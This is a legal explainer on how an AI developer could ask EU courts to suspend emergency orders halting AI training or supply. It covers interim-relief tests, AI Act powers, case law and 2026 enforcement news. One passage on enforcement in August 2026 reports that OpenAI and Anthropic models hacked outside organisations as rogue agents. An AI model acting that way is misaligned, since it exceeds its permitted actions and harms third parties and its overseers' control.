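# Interim court relief against emergency halts of AI development in the EU

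## What interim relief is and how the EU General Court decides on it

Interim relief is a temporary court order that protects a party until the court decides the case itself. In European Union law, it matters most to companies that believe an official decision is unlawful and would be seriously harmed by obeying it during the lawsuit. For an AI developer, the most worrying such decision is a halt order, a binding act of a public authority that stops the developer from training, running or supplying an AI model for a fixed or open period. No court appears to have ruled on such an order yet, but the EU's rules on interim relief are general. Companies already invoke them over blocked mergers, lapsed medicine authorisations and withdrawn bank licences, and AI developers could invoke them over a halt order.

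Suppose the European Commission, the EU's executive, orders a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models) to stop a training run. The lab thinks the Commission has its facts wrong and asks the General Court, which hears companies' challenges to acts of EU institutions, to annul the order. The lab must still keep the run stopped. Under Article 278 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016), or TFEU, a lawsuit has no suspensory effect, meaning that the contested act stays in force unless the court decides otherwise.

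This rule rests on a presumption of legality. In *equensWorldline v ECB*, a recent order on interim relief, the President of the General Court (2025) explained that acts of EU institutions count as lawful until a court annuls them, so a judge may suspend one only exceptionally. However, the EU courts also treat interim measures as an essential part of effective judicial protection, because a victory in court would be worth much less if the winner had no protection against damage in the meantime, as Türk (2025) explains in *Interim relief*. The main action, the lawsuit seeking annulment, takes well over a year on average, according to Rodriguez and Garcia do Fôjo (2023) in *Practicalities & Pitfalls of Interim Measures by EU Courts*, a guide by two practising lawyers. A lab that won after that long could resume training, but competitors might have overtaken its model several times by then.

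### Suspension and other interim measures

The TFEU provides two forms of interim relief. The simpler is under Article 278, where the judge can suspend the contested act until a stated date or the final judgment. A lab that obtained a suspension could restart its run at once. Article 279 more broadly lets the court prescribe "any necessary interim measures" in a case before it.

The wider power lets judges grant relief when there is no EU act to suspend, as in a dispute over Poland's Białowieża forest. In March 2016 the Polish environment minister approved more logging in the forest to fight the spruce bark beetle, and in July 2017 the Commission sued Poland for breaking EU nature-protection law. Because the Commission was challenging a state's conduct, it relied on Article 279 and asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, to order Poland to stop felling. In *European Commission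 v Republic of Poland* (2017), the Court held that Article 279 allows it to give directions to the other party, set their scope itself, and add further measures on its own initiative to make them effective. It ordered Poland to stop logging in the listed habitats, except where public safety strictly required it, and to report within 15 days on how it was complying. If the Court later found a breach, Poland would pay at least €100,000 a day.

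A lab would normally want plain suspension. Rodriguez and Garcia do Fôjo note that an applicant must show that the relief would change its legal position, so the lab would need Article 279 where suspension alone would not do that. For example, if the Commission had refused a request to end a halt early, suspending the refusal would leave the halt in place. Article 279 could in principle also allow a compromise, such as letting the lab continue training on condition that nobody outside the company uses the model. Nobody has tried this with an AI system, but the public-safety exception in the Białowieża order was a similar compromise.

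### Three tests, in any order

The applicant must show a prima facie case, meaning at least one legal argument serious enough to need full examination. It must also show urgency, meaning that without interim relief it would suffer serious and irreparable damage before the final judgment. Finally, where appropriate, the judge balances the interests at stake by comparing the harm from suspending the act with the harm from leaving it in force.

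These conditions are cumulative, so a request must meet all of them. The judge may examine them in any order. Rodriguez and Garcia do Fôjo report that in practice judges start with urgency and that most applications fail at that step. They add that, as an exception, the judge must immediately suspend a decision that lacks even the appearance of legality, without examining the other conditions.

The judge can choose the order of the tests, and in *equensWorldline* the President of the General Court assumed that the request passed the first two and dismissed it on the third. The applicant, a German payments company, had bid for a European Central Bank (ECB) contract worth up to €58 million for the secure exchange of payment information in the planned digital euro. The ECB ranked the company second, and the company asked the court to suspend that decision. The President found that the company's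 interest was private and financial, and partly hypothetical because a new tender might have gone to another bidder anyway. He weighed this against the interest in a public project with many suppliers and a tight schedule, in which a delay to one contract would hold up the rest. He added that the geopolitical situation had made the project more important, because electronic payments in the euro area depend on foreign providers.

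Something similar could happen to a lab. Its lawyers might spend most of their effort on the flaws in the halt order and the damage to the company, and the court might then decide without discussing either.

### From filing to ruling

Articles 156 to 161 of the Rules of Procedure of the General Court (2024) govern requests for interim relief. A request to suspend an act is admissible only if the applicant has already challenged that act before the court by bringing a main action. The action and the request can be lodged on the same day, as equensWorldline did on 31 July 2025. The applicant can make the request at any time while the main action is pending, but the judge may take a late request as a sign that the matter was not urgent.

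The request must be a separate document. This is a trivial rule that, according to Rodriguez and Garcia do Fôjo, applicants often break, by writing the request into the application that opens the main action. The result is automatic dismissal. In its Practice Rules, in force since September 2024, the General Court adds that the request must be intelligible on its own, without reference to the main application or its annexes, and in principle no longer than 25 pages. Within those pages the applicant sets out:

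- the subject of the case and the legal arguments behind the main action;
- the exact measures it wants;
- the reasons for urgency, with documentary evidence.

The applicant must submit all the available evidence with the request. The judge needs "specific and precise information", backed where appropriate by certified documents, to assess what would probably happen if the court refused relief. The applicant must make its arguments in the body of the request, using annexes only to support them, and cannot count on a later hearing to add what is missing.

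This is probably the hardest part of the procedure for a lab to do quickly. It would have to document the state of the run, its contracts for computing power and its finances. It would also have to explain, within 25 pages, why a pause of some months would cause irreparable damage, to a judge who is unlikely to have experience training neural networks. A lab that began collecting these documents on the Monday of the halt would lose days compared with one that had prepared them in advance.

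The court then serves the request on the institution, and the President sets a short period for its reply, typically two weeks. In *equensWorldline*, the ECB replied on 15 August, fifteen days after the filing. The President may put questions to the parties, order inquiries or hold a hearing, but nobody has a right to a hearing. He decided *equensWorldline* on the written submissions alone. The Białowieża case had two hearings, one before the Vice-President of the Court of Justice and another before fifteen judges, after Poland asked for the larger bench.

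The President of the General Court can dismiss a weak request for interim relief without waiting for the other side's reply. Alcogroup, a company under antitrust investigation over bioethanol, asked the General Court to suspend the Commission's inquiries. The Court of Justice recorded on appeal that the President dismissed the request before the Commission had replied and before its deadline to reply had passed.

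The court rules by reasoned order, which it serves on the parties immediately. equensWorldline received its order on 22 October 2025, twelve weeks after filing. The court usually leaves the decision on legal costs until the judgment in the main action.

### What happens to the order afterwards

An order in a lab's favour would give it fairly weak protection. The order has only interim effect and does not bind the judges who later decide the main action. It lapses when they deliver their judgment, unless the President has fixed a date in the order. Either side can ask at any time for the order to be changed or cancelled because circumstances have changed. The Commission might well do so if the model whose training the President had allowed to continue produced a worrying new test result.

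The President may also make relief conditional on security, a sum or guarantee that the applicant lodges with the court. In the Białowieża case, Poland asked for security of 3.24 billion złoty, its estimate of the cost of leaving the beetle-infested trees alone. The Court of Justice refused. It held that security makes sense only if the party lodging it would be liable for the sums in question and might become insolvent, and there was no reason to think that the EU could not pay. It is not obvious that a lab would owe anybody money for training a model while the halt was suspended, even if the suspension later ended. If it might, the court could reasonably ask whether a lab that had borrowed heavily to build data centres would be able to pay.

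A refused applicant can reapply only on new facts. Otherwise, it can appeal to the Court of Justice. Article 57 of the Statute of the Court of Justice of the European Union gives the parties two months from notification to challenge an interim order. Rodriguez and Garcia do Fôjo add the customary ten days to that period. The Court's Vice-President has heard these appeals since November 2012, under a decision of the Court of Justice (2012) that transferred the task from its President.

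The appeal covers points of law only. If the President of the General Court found as a fact that the lab could survive the pause, rearguing the figures would not be enough. The lab would have to show that he used the wrong legal test or broke a procedural rule to its disadvantage. The appeal also does not suspend the President's order. A lab that lost would remain halted while it appealed. If the lab had won and the Commission appealed, training could continue unless the Commission persuaded the Vice-President to suspend the order in the meantime.

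### Relief before the other side has replied

All this takes weeks, and a lab with thousands of idle processors will want an answer in days. Under Article 157(2) of the Rules of Procedure, the President may grant a request before the other side has submitted its observations. This is called an ex parte order. It lasts until the full ruling, and the President can change or cancel it without being asked. An applicant who wants one must say so on the first page of the request, so that the registry can deal with it immediately.

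In the Białowieża case, the Commission lodged its request on 20 July 2017 and asked for relief before Poland's reply, because old trees were being felled every day. The Vice-President of the Court of Justice provisionally granted the request on 27 July. He ordered Poland to stop its active forest management in the protected habitats and to stop removing centuries-old dead spruces, except where public safety was at stake. Poland replied on 4 August. The provisional order remained in place for almost four months, until the full ruling of 20 November replaced it with a ban that would last until the final judgment.

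In September the Commission submitted satellite images and argued that the felling had continued despite the court's order. Poland answered that it had cut trees only for public safety. The judges did not decide who was right, but they doubted Poland's compliance enough to announce the daily penalty.

A second, even quicker example involved ANKO, a Greek company that had won a General Court judgment obliging the Commission to pay research grants it had been withholding. The Commission appealed and, on 17 February 2014, asked for the judgment to be suspended. The Court of Justice recounted in *European Commission v ANKO AE Antiprosopeion, Emporiou kai Viomichanias* (2014) that its Vice-President provisionally suspended the judgment on 21 February, eleven days before ANKO replied. The Commission worried that ANKO was close to insolvency and that it would never recover any money it paid the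 company.

*equensWorldline* probably does not belong with the other two cases. The President issued an order on 21 August 2025, two months before the full ruling, but only after hearing from the ECB, which had replied six days earlier. The order's effect is also unclear, because the court has not published it and the October ruling cites it without describing its content. The natural guess is that it temporarily stopped the ECB from signing the contract. If so, the ban ended before the full ruling. Blockworks reported in *ECB picks providers for digital euro components* that the ECB announced on 2 October that it had signed framework agreements for secure information exchange, with equensWorldline as one of the two suppliers.

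| Case | Request | First order | Other side's reply | Full ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission v Poland | 20 July 2017 | 27 July 2017 | 4 August 2017 | 20 November 2017 |
| Commission v ANKO | 17 February 2014 | 21 February 2014 | 4 March 2014 | 8 April 2014 |
| equensWorldline v ECB | 31 July 2025 | 21 August 2025 (unpublished) | 15 August 2025 | 22 October 2025 |

The two clear examples show that an EU court can act within four to seven days, but they should encourage a lab only moderately. The Commission was the applicant in both, and it feared a loss that no later judgment could reverse. In the forest case, the Court of Justice of the European Union said in its press release that the damage at stake was to the interests of the European Union, represented by the Commission. A lab would be asking for the same treatment against the Commission, and in its own commercial interest.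 It would have to explain what it stood to lose in the two weeks before the Commission's reply, and the loss of two weeks of training may not be enough.

Presidents sometimes refuse requests for immediate measures. In the summer of 2019, in case T-568/19 R, the President of the General Court saw no scope for such measures and gave the Commission until 4 September to reply.

Rodriguez and Garcia do Fôjo also describe an informal route, in which the judge may ask the institution whether it will hold off from implementing its decision until the interim ruling. If it agrees, the status quo holds and nobody needs an ex parte order. This works well when, for example, the Commission is about to publish a document that contains business secrets, since a few weeks' delay does it little harm. After an emergency halt, however, the Commission would have to agree to let an activity resume that it had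 just declared too dangerous to continue. It might agree to something smaller, such as time to shut the run down in an orderly way and save the model's current state.

### Speeding up the main action

Another way to shorten the wait is to speed up the main action. Under Articles 151 to 155 of its Rules of Procedure, the General Court can use an expedited procedure for particularly urgent cases. This procedure leads to a final judgment rather than provisional relief, and the applicant does not have to prove irreparable damage. But the halt order remains in force until the court rules, and the rules set no date for that judgment.

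The lab would have to request an expedited procedure on the day it lodges the main action, again in a separate document. The request alone shortens the institution's time for its defence to one month, with a second month added only if the court refuses to expedite. If the court agrees, the case takes priority over others, the parties in principle exchange written pleadings only once, and a hearing follows promptly. The court can also limit the length of the pleadings and the arguments it will consider. If a party ignores such a limit, the court may return the case to the ordinary procedure.

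Expediting the case mainly disadvantages the applicant. The main application should not exceed 25 pages. The General Court recommends that applicants mark the arguments they are willing to drop if the Court expedites the case, and attach an abridged version without them. A lab would have to choose between, for example, a complaint that the Commission never heard its side and a long technical attack on the Commission's evidence of danger. It also normally couldn't reply in writing to the Commission's defence. This could hurt the lab in a dispute about what a model can do, because much of the relevant evidence may appear for the first time in that defence.

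A lab can ask for interim relief and an expedited procedure together, and the two affect each other. In the Białowieża case, the President of the Court of Justice gave the main action priority in August 2017 and put it on the expedited track in October, on his own initiative. The judges cited this when they confirmed the logging ban, because it meant Poland would have to put up with the ban for a shorter time. The Commission could similarly argue that a lab should be able to hold out if a final judgment is only some months away.

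### Two limits built into the system

Nõmm and Lefèvre (2023), in *The availability of interim measures before the General Court*, find that the EU courts have recently become more flexible about the conditions for relief. They also identify two remaining structural limits that, in their view, may seem questionable. The applicant must still show irreparable damage, and it cannot obtain any protection before bringing the action for annulment.

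The first limit is hard on a company that would lose mostly money and time. The courts have relaxed it in some areas. In *equensWorldline*, the President recalled that a losing bidder for a public contract who shows a particularly serious prima facie case must prove that its damage is serious, but not that it is irreparable. This exception generally applies only until the parties sign the contract, and it is based on the special features of public procurement. A lab under a halt order would have to persuade the President to extend it beyond procurement.

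How much the second limit would matter depends on how the halt arrives. If the lab learned on a Friday that an order was coming on Monday, it could not ask the General Court to keep things as they were over the weekend. It could file after the order as soon as its lawyers had prepared the application, so the direct delay would be a matter of days. A less visible harm is to the quality of the main action. An applicant normally has two months to prepare an action for annulment, and a lab that wants relief in the first week has to give up nearly all of that time. It cannot freely repair a hurried application later, because the court admits new legal arguments during a case only on the conditions in Article 84 of its Rules of Procedure.

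## Which orders could halt AI work in the EU, and which court hears the challenge

No EU law gives the Commission an express power to make a lab stop training a model. The Commission's powers over labs come mainly from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, and they concern the supply of models in Europe. The Commission could still halt a lab's work using one of two powers connected with the AI Act, the governments of the member states could do so by adopting an emergency regulation, or a national authority could act alone. These orders differ in how much warning the lab gets and in whether the lab must challenge them in the General Court or a national court.

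Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model is the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce dangers such as loss of control. The Commission supervises these companies through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots or recruitment tools.

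### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

The European Commission's *Article 93*, a page of its online guide to the AI Act, gives the text of the Act's most severe power. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request risk reduction only after evaluating the model and finding a serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at EU level. The text sets no such condition for a recall, although a recall is much harsher. The Commission could therefore argue that it may request a recall without evaluating the model, though a lab would dispute this.

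The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal keeps a system already in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall returns a system to the provider or disables it. For a model that runs on the lab's own servers, either measure would probably mean cutting off European customers. If the lab had published the model's weights, it could stop distributing them but could not retrieve copies already downloaded.

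A halt under Article 93 would usually come after a long exchange with the Commission. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the AI Office can escalate from demanding documents to testing the model itself, with access to its source code if necessary, and then to requesting measures. Testing takes staff, and days before the powers took effect, the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). During this process, a lab would have weeks or months to collect the evidence it needed for court.

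Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, but it does not have to. If the lab offers commitments during the dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision. A lab can avoid a recall this way, but if it had offered to hold back a model, it would find it hard to persuade a judge to suspend a commitment the lab itself proposed.

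Article 94 of the Act gives providers a firmer right to a hearing by extending to them the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Under that regulation, a company has at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts against it. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

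Article 93 sets no time limit, so a restriction could last until the Commission lifted it or a court annulled it. If a provider ignores the request, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

### Urgent interim measures by the Commission

In July 2026, the Commission gave itself a faster power to order interim measures against a provider, including keeping a model off the market. The power is in Article 5(3) of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has been in force since 10 August and mostly deals with the procedure for evaluating models and fining providers. Interim measures are easily confused with interim relief, which the provider would ask the court for after the Commission imposed the measures.

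The Commission needs a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the AI Act, and urgency due to a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. On paper, this test is easier to meet than the one a lab faces when it asks for a suspension, because the lab must show that its own damage would be irreparable, not just serious.

The infringement requirement gives a lab some protection, because a dangerous model is not enough by itself. But the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is broad, and after a serious accident the Commission could probably find that the lab's assessment had fallen short in some way.

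Article 5(3) does not mention a hearing, whereas a provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages. The ten-working-day rule might still apply to interim measures, but the grounds of urgency in Article 5(3) closely follow the wording of the exception to that rule. A lab will therefore probably be heard after the order rather than before it.

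The regulation also sets no maximum duration for an order. The Commission could include an end date, but the text does not require one.

The Commission may order interim measures "before opening proceedings" for a fine. Read literally, this ends the power once proceedings open, when the Commission's suspicions would normally be strongest. That limit may be accidental, and the Commission would presumably reply that the words mean "even before". It is also unclear what would happen to an interim measure already in force when proceedings open.

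The penalty for disobeying interim measures is also uncertain. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, but it predates the implementing regulation by two years and does not mention interim measures. The Commission could still fine the lab for the underlying infringement. A lab would also contest whether an implementing regulation can create the power to order interim measures.

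### The WhatsApp order against Meta

The Commission does not appear to have used Article 5(3) yet, but in June 2026 it used a similar power in competition law. In October 2025 Meta had banned rival AI assistants from the interface through which businesses connect to WhatsApp, leaving only its own available there. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the Commission opened an investigation in December and sent Meta its formal objections in February. Meta readmitted its rivals in March for a fee, which the Commission regarded as equivalent to the ban. In April the Commission sent further objections and said it intended to order Meta to restore access.

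On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to let rival AI chatbots back into WhatsApp within five working days, on the old terms and free of charge. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reported that the order lasts until the end of the investigation or June 2029. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The order was the second of its kind under the current competition rules, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom.

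Meta had only five working days to change its product, but it had expected the order for months. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026) reports that replies to the objections arrived on 2 March and that an oral hearing took place on 5 May. Under Article 5(3), a lab could get the same deadline without the four months of warning.

Meta immediately said it would go to court. The law firm Steptoe explained that Meta could challenge the interim order without waiting for the investigation to end. Meta's lawyers, Slaughter and May, state that Meta filed its action at the General Court in August 2026, more than seven weeks after the order. *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026) reported the case on 17 August.

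Neither the law firm's announcement nor this report mentions a request for suspension, so it is unclear whether Meta made one. If Meta requested suspension only in August, it would have had to explain why relief was urgent when the compliance deadline had passed in June. In October the Commission published the full decision, in which it rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

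Such a request would have had some chance of success. On 3 July 2001, under older competition rules, the Commission ordered the data company IMS Health to license to competitors the map that it used to organise German pharmaceutical sales data. The President of what is now the General Court provisionally suspended the order on 10 August and confirmed the suspension in October. That order required a company to share something it owned, whereas a lab would have to persuade the President to suspend an order against a model that the Commission considered dangerous.

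### An emergency regulation by the Council

The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, could go further than the AI Act. Article 122 TFEU allows it to adopt measures proposed by the Commission that are "appropriate to the economic situation", especially when severe difficulties arise in the supply of certain products. The Council decides by qualified majority, so no single government can block the measure, and the European Parliament has no vote.

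The Council can act quickly. On 20 July 2022, after Russia had cut gas deliveries, the Commission proposed a regulation to reduce gas consumption across the EU, and the Council adopted it sixteen days later, on 5 August. The regulation set a voluntary reduction target of 15% and allowed the Council to make the target compulsory if supplies became critical. It was to apply for one year, but the Council later extended it.

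An Article 122 regulation on AI could in theory ban training runs above a set amount of computing power anywhere in the EU, or forbid labs to use a class of models internally. It would not have to name a company or find that anyone had broken a rule, and labs would have no right to a hearing before the Council adopted it. The treaty sets no maximum duration, although the 2022 energy measures had end dates. Nobody has used Article 122 in this way, and a lab would dispute that a danger from AI concerns "the economic situation".

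### Orders from national authorities

Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a national market surveillance authority must examine an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, its system faces a provisional ban from the national market. The ten-working-day hearing rule also applies, with the same exception for urgency.

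A national ban can spread to other member states. The authority that issues it must notify them and the Commission. If none of them objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other states must act too. If one of them objects, the Commission decides whether the ban was justified.

Article 79 may matter less to a frontier lab than it seems, because it concerns systems rather than models. Christoph also noted in May 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act then under negotiation, would give the AI Office exclusive authority over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. That would include a chatbot that a lab builds on its own model.

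National authorities also have powers outside the AI Act. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority issued an urgent order under EU privacy law requiring OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there, negotiated with the authority instead of challenging the order in court, and restored the service on 28 April. This may be the closest Europe has come to an emergency halt of an AI service, although the reason was privacy rather than a dangerous model.

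National emergency and police powers are broader and vary from country to country. German police laws, for example, contain general clauses that allow the authorities to take necessary measures against a concrete danger to public safety. The authorities might use them to close a building or cut off its power. The Commission has no police force, so if a lab in Munich or Paris refused to stop a training run, only national officials could go in and switch off the machines.

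### Training, internal use and computers abroad

A restriction, withdrawal or recall applies to a model's availability on the market. It would not by itself stop a lab from training the next model or letting its own researchers use the existing one. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider can also say it has shut down the model in question and now uses a different one.

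The Commission told Soares that providers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". It also learns of some runs early, because providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The Commission could argue that a lab training a model without adequate safeguards is already infringing the Act, which would allow the Commission to order measures during training. The list of interim measures in Article 5(3) is not exhaustive, so the Commission could conceivably order the lab to stop the run.

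The opposing view relies on the AI Act being a law about products. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described it to Soares as "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing a product on the market, and saw no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, adds that the duties should not apply to a lab's own model used purely internally, unless the use is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights.

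The strongest case for stopping a training run would therefore concern a model that the lab already sells in Europe and is training further. It would be much harder to use the AI Act to stop the training of a new model that has never left the lab. The Commission might instead ask for a narrower measure, such as the internet access restrictions that Pandit suggested.

An EU order would have even less direct effect on training in the United States, where many of the largest runs take place. The AI Act applies to any provider that places models on the EU market, wherever its offices are. The Commission can therefore order a Californian lab to stop supplying a model to customers in Germany, but it cannot send inspectors to switch off a data centre in Texas. The lab could comply with the order and still train in the United States and sell its model outside the EU.

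The Commission's leverage over such a lab is financial. A fine depends on worldwide turnover, and national authorities in the EU can enforce it against the lab's European subsidiaries, bank accounts and unpaid customer invoices. Collecting it in the United States would require the help of American courts, which are traditionally reluctant to enforce foreign penalties. A lab with large European revenues would have good reason to comply. It could instead leave the European market, but that would not cancel a fine for earlier conduct.

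In competition law, the Commission can act against conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Intel v Commission* (2017). The Commission might try to extend this reasoning to a training run in Texas that endangered people in Europe. No court has decided whether it can, and the AI Act defines its scope mainly by reference to the European market.

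Under a realistic EU order, most American labs would lose European customers rather than training time. A lab that trains in Europe could lose training time too, but that risk comes mostly from the Council or a national government.

### Which court hears the case

| Order | Issued by | Hearing beforehand | Duration | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 93 measure | Commission | Ten working days, unless urgent | No stated limit | General Court |
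| Article 5(3) interim measure | Commission | Probably none | No stated limit | General Court |
| Article 122 regulation | Council | None for companies | Depends on the regulation | General Court if it needs no implementing measures, otherwise usually a national court |
| Article 79 measure | National market surveillance authority | Ten working days, unless urgent | No fixed limit | National court |
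| Emergency or police order | National or local authority | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | National court |

Which court hears the challenge depends on who issued the order. Only the EU courts can declare an EU act invalid, so a lab cannot avoid the General Court by suing the Commission in Dublin or Munich. The General Court cannot annul an order by a national authority such as the Bavarian police.

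Under Article 263 TFEU, a company can always challenge a decision addressed to it. An Article 122 regulation would have no addressee, so the company would have to show that the regulation directly concerned it and needed no implementing measures. A flat ban on training above a threshold might need none. If the regulation left national authorities to issue the stop orders, the company would normally sue in a national court and argue there that the regulation was invalid.

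#### Is a "request" a decision?

Article 93 uses the word "request", and people can usually refuse a request. The wording matters because the lab can apply for suspension only if it also brings a main action, and it can bring one only against an act with binding legal effects.

The leading case is *IBM v Commission*. In December 1980 the Commission told IBM that it had opened competition proceedings and sent the company a statement of objections. IBM asked the Court of Justice to annul both steps. In 1981 the Court held that a company can challenge a measure, whatever its form, if it binds the company and affects its interests by "bringing about a distinct change" in its legal position. In a procedure with several stages, the company must normally wait for the final decision, since it can then raise any defects in the earlier steps. The Court therefore held IBM's action inadmissible.

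An Article 93 request would probably pass this test if it named a measure and set a deadline. A provider that had been free to sell its model could then be fined for selling it, which is a distinct change in its legal position. The Commission could reply that Article 93 uses the word "decision" only for making commitments binding, and that the provider could wait and challenge any fine. This reply is weak, because the provider would have to risk 3% of its turnover to get a hearing. The implementing regulation also calls a request for access to a model a "decision requesting access", so a request can be a decision. No court has ruled on the point.

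Interim measures under Article 5(3) are easier to classify. The Commission must adopt them "by decision". They are provisional but take effect immediately. In *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), a competition case, the Court of Justice required the Commission to adopt interim measures in a form that an injured party could challenge in court.

A lab has the least protection against informal pressure. If an official telephoned its chief executive and suggested a voluntary pause, a court would have no act to annul and so could not suspend one. The same is generally true of an invitation to a structured dialogue. A lab that wanted to be able to challenge a demand in court could ask the Commission to put it in a formal decision, though that decision might be unfavourable.

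#### Missing the deadline

A lab that misses the deadline of two months and ten days for its main action normally cannot revive the argument elsewhere.

The rule comes from *TWD Textilwerke Deggendorf* (1994). TWD, a German textile company, had received state aid that the Commission declared unlawful in 1986. The Commission had addressed its decision to Germany, but the German government sent TWD a copy and told it that it could sue. TWD did not sue, but when the German authorities moved to recover the money, it argued in a German court that the Commission's decision was invalid. The Court of Justice held that the decision bound the German court, because TWD could "without any doubt" have challenged it in time and allowing a later challenge would have largely defeated the deadline.

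The rule applies even more clearly to a lab that receives a decision in its own name. Suppose the lab did not challenge the decision within two months, and a national authority later cut off its service to carry out the Commission's decision. The lab could challenge the authority's own mistakes in a national court, but not the validity of the Commission's decision. A plea of illegality, the argument that an act is unlawful because the general rule it is based on is unlawful, would not help either, because it works only against general rules, not individual decisions.

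The uncertainty over the word "request" makes the deadline easier to miss. A lab might assume that an Article 93 letter was not binding, wait for a fine, and then learn from the court that the letter was a decision and that the time to challenge it had passed. The safe course is to sue within two months of anything that looks like an order, even though the court might find the action premature.

A customer, such as a hospital that lost access to a model because of a Commission decision, would not be the decision's addressee and might have no clear right to sue in the General Court. *TWD* would then not prevent the hospital from questioning the decision's validity in a national court, if it could find a national measure to challenge.

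### Enforcement between August and December 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Two days earlier, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had hacked outside organisations. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with providers as the Commission's first tool of choice, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

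MLex reported that the Commission sent its first information requests in late August, to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

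Also in September, Soares reported that the Commission had acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file an incident report about an episode in May, as the AI Act requires. This kind of lapse could support a prima facie finding of infringement. To impose an interim measure, the Commission would also need to show an urgent risk of serious damage, and a missing report about a past event does not establish one.

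By October the Commission was looking specifically at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

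As of 6 December, no restriction, recall or interim measure appears to have followed. That day, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cited a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against the two companies could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

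If the Commission opens proceedings, neither lab will have a halt order to challenge. Under *IBM*, opening proceedings is a preparatory step, so the labs would have to wait for a decision that binds them. On the literal reading of Article 5(3), the Commission would also lose its power to order interim measures in those cases once it opened proceedings, and would have to rely on Article 93 to get a model off the market quickly.

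## The first test: a prima facie case against the halt order

The open questions about the Commission's powers would help a lab most at the first of the three tests, the prima facie case. The judge leaves the final ruling on whether the halt order is lawful to the main action. In *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024), the Vice-President of the Court of Justice explained that the applicant needs only one plea (a legal argument for annulling the act) that appears at first sight "not unfounded". Other orders use the equivalent phrase "not without reasonable substance". An applicant can meet this standard by raising a complex legal question whose answer is not immediately obvious, because such a question needs full examination in the main action. A major legal disagreement between the parties is also enough.

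Amazon met the standard with an argument that the Commission considered hopeless. The Commission had designated Amazon's shop a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, so Amazon had to publish a searchable register of the advertisements on its site. Amazon argued that this duty, which EU legislators had written into the DSA, violated its right to privacy and its freedom to conduct a business. The Vice-President agreed with the Commission that other laws already required Amazon to disclose some of the information, and he was prepared to assume that the legislators had broad discretion. He still found a prima facie case because no clear precedent settled whether they had exceeded that discretion. Amazon lost on the balance of interests later in the same order.

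A lab would be better placed than Amazon on precedent, because no court has yet interpreted the Commission's powers over AI models. The court could suspend the Commission's order even if the order was itself only temporary. In *IMS Health Inc. v Commission of the European Communities* (2001), the President of the Court of First Instance held that he could provisionally suspend a Commission decision that itself imposed provisional measures.

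### When a very strong case relaxes urgency

A good legal argument does not normally excuse an applicant from proving urgency. In *Austria v Council* (2001), a dispute over lorry traffic through the Alps, the President of the Court of Justice held that a judge may consider the strength of the pleas when assessing urgency and balancing the interests. But the applicant must still show serious and irreparable damage. Companies usually find this harder when their losses are financial, so a lab would want an excellent legal argument to make up for weak evidence of damage.

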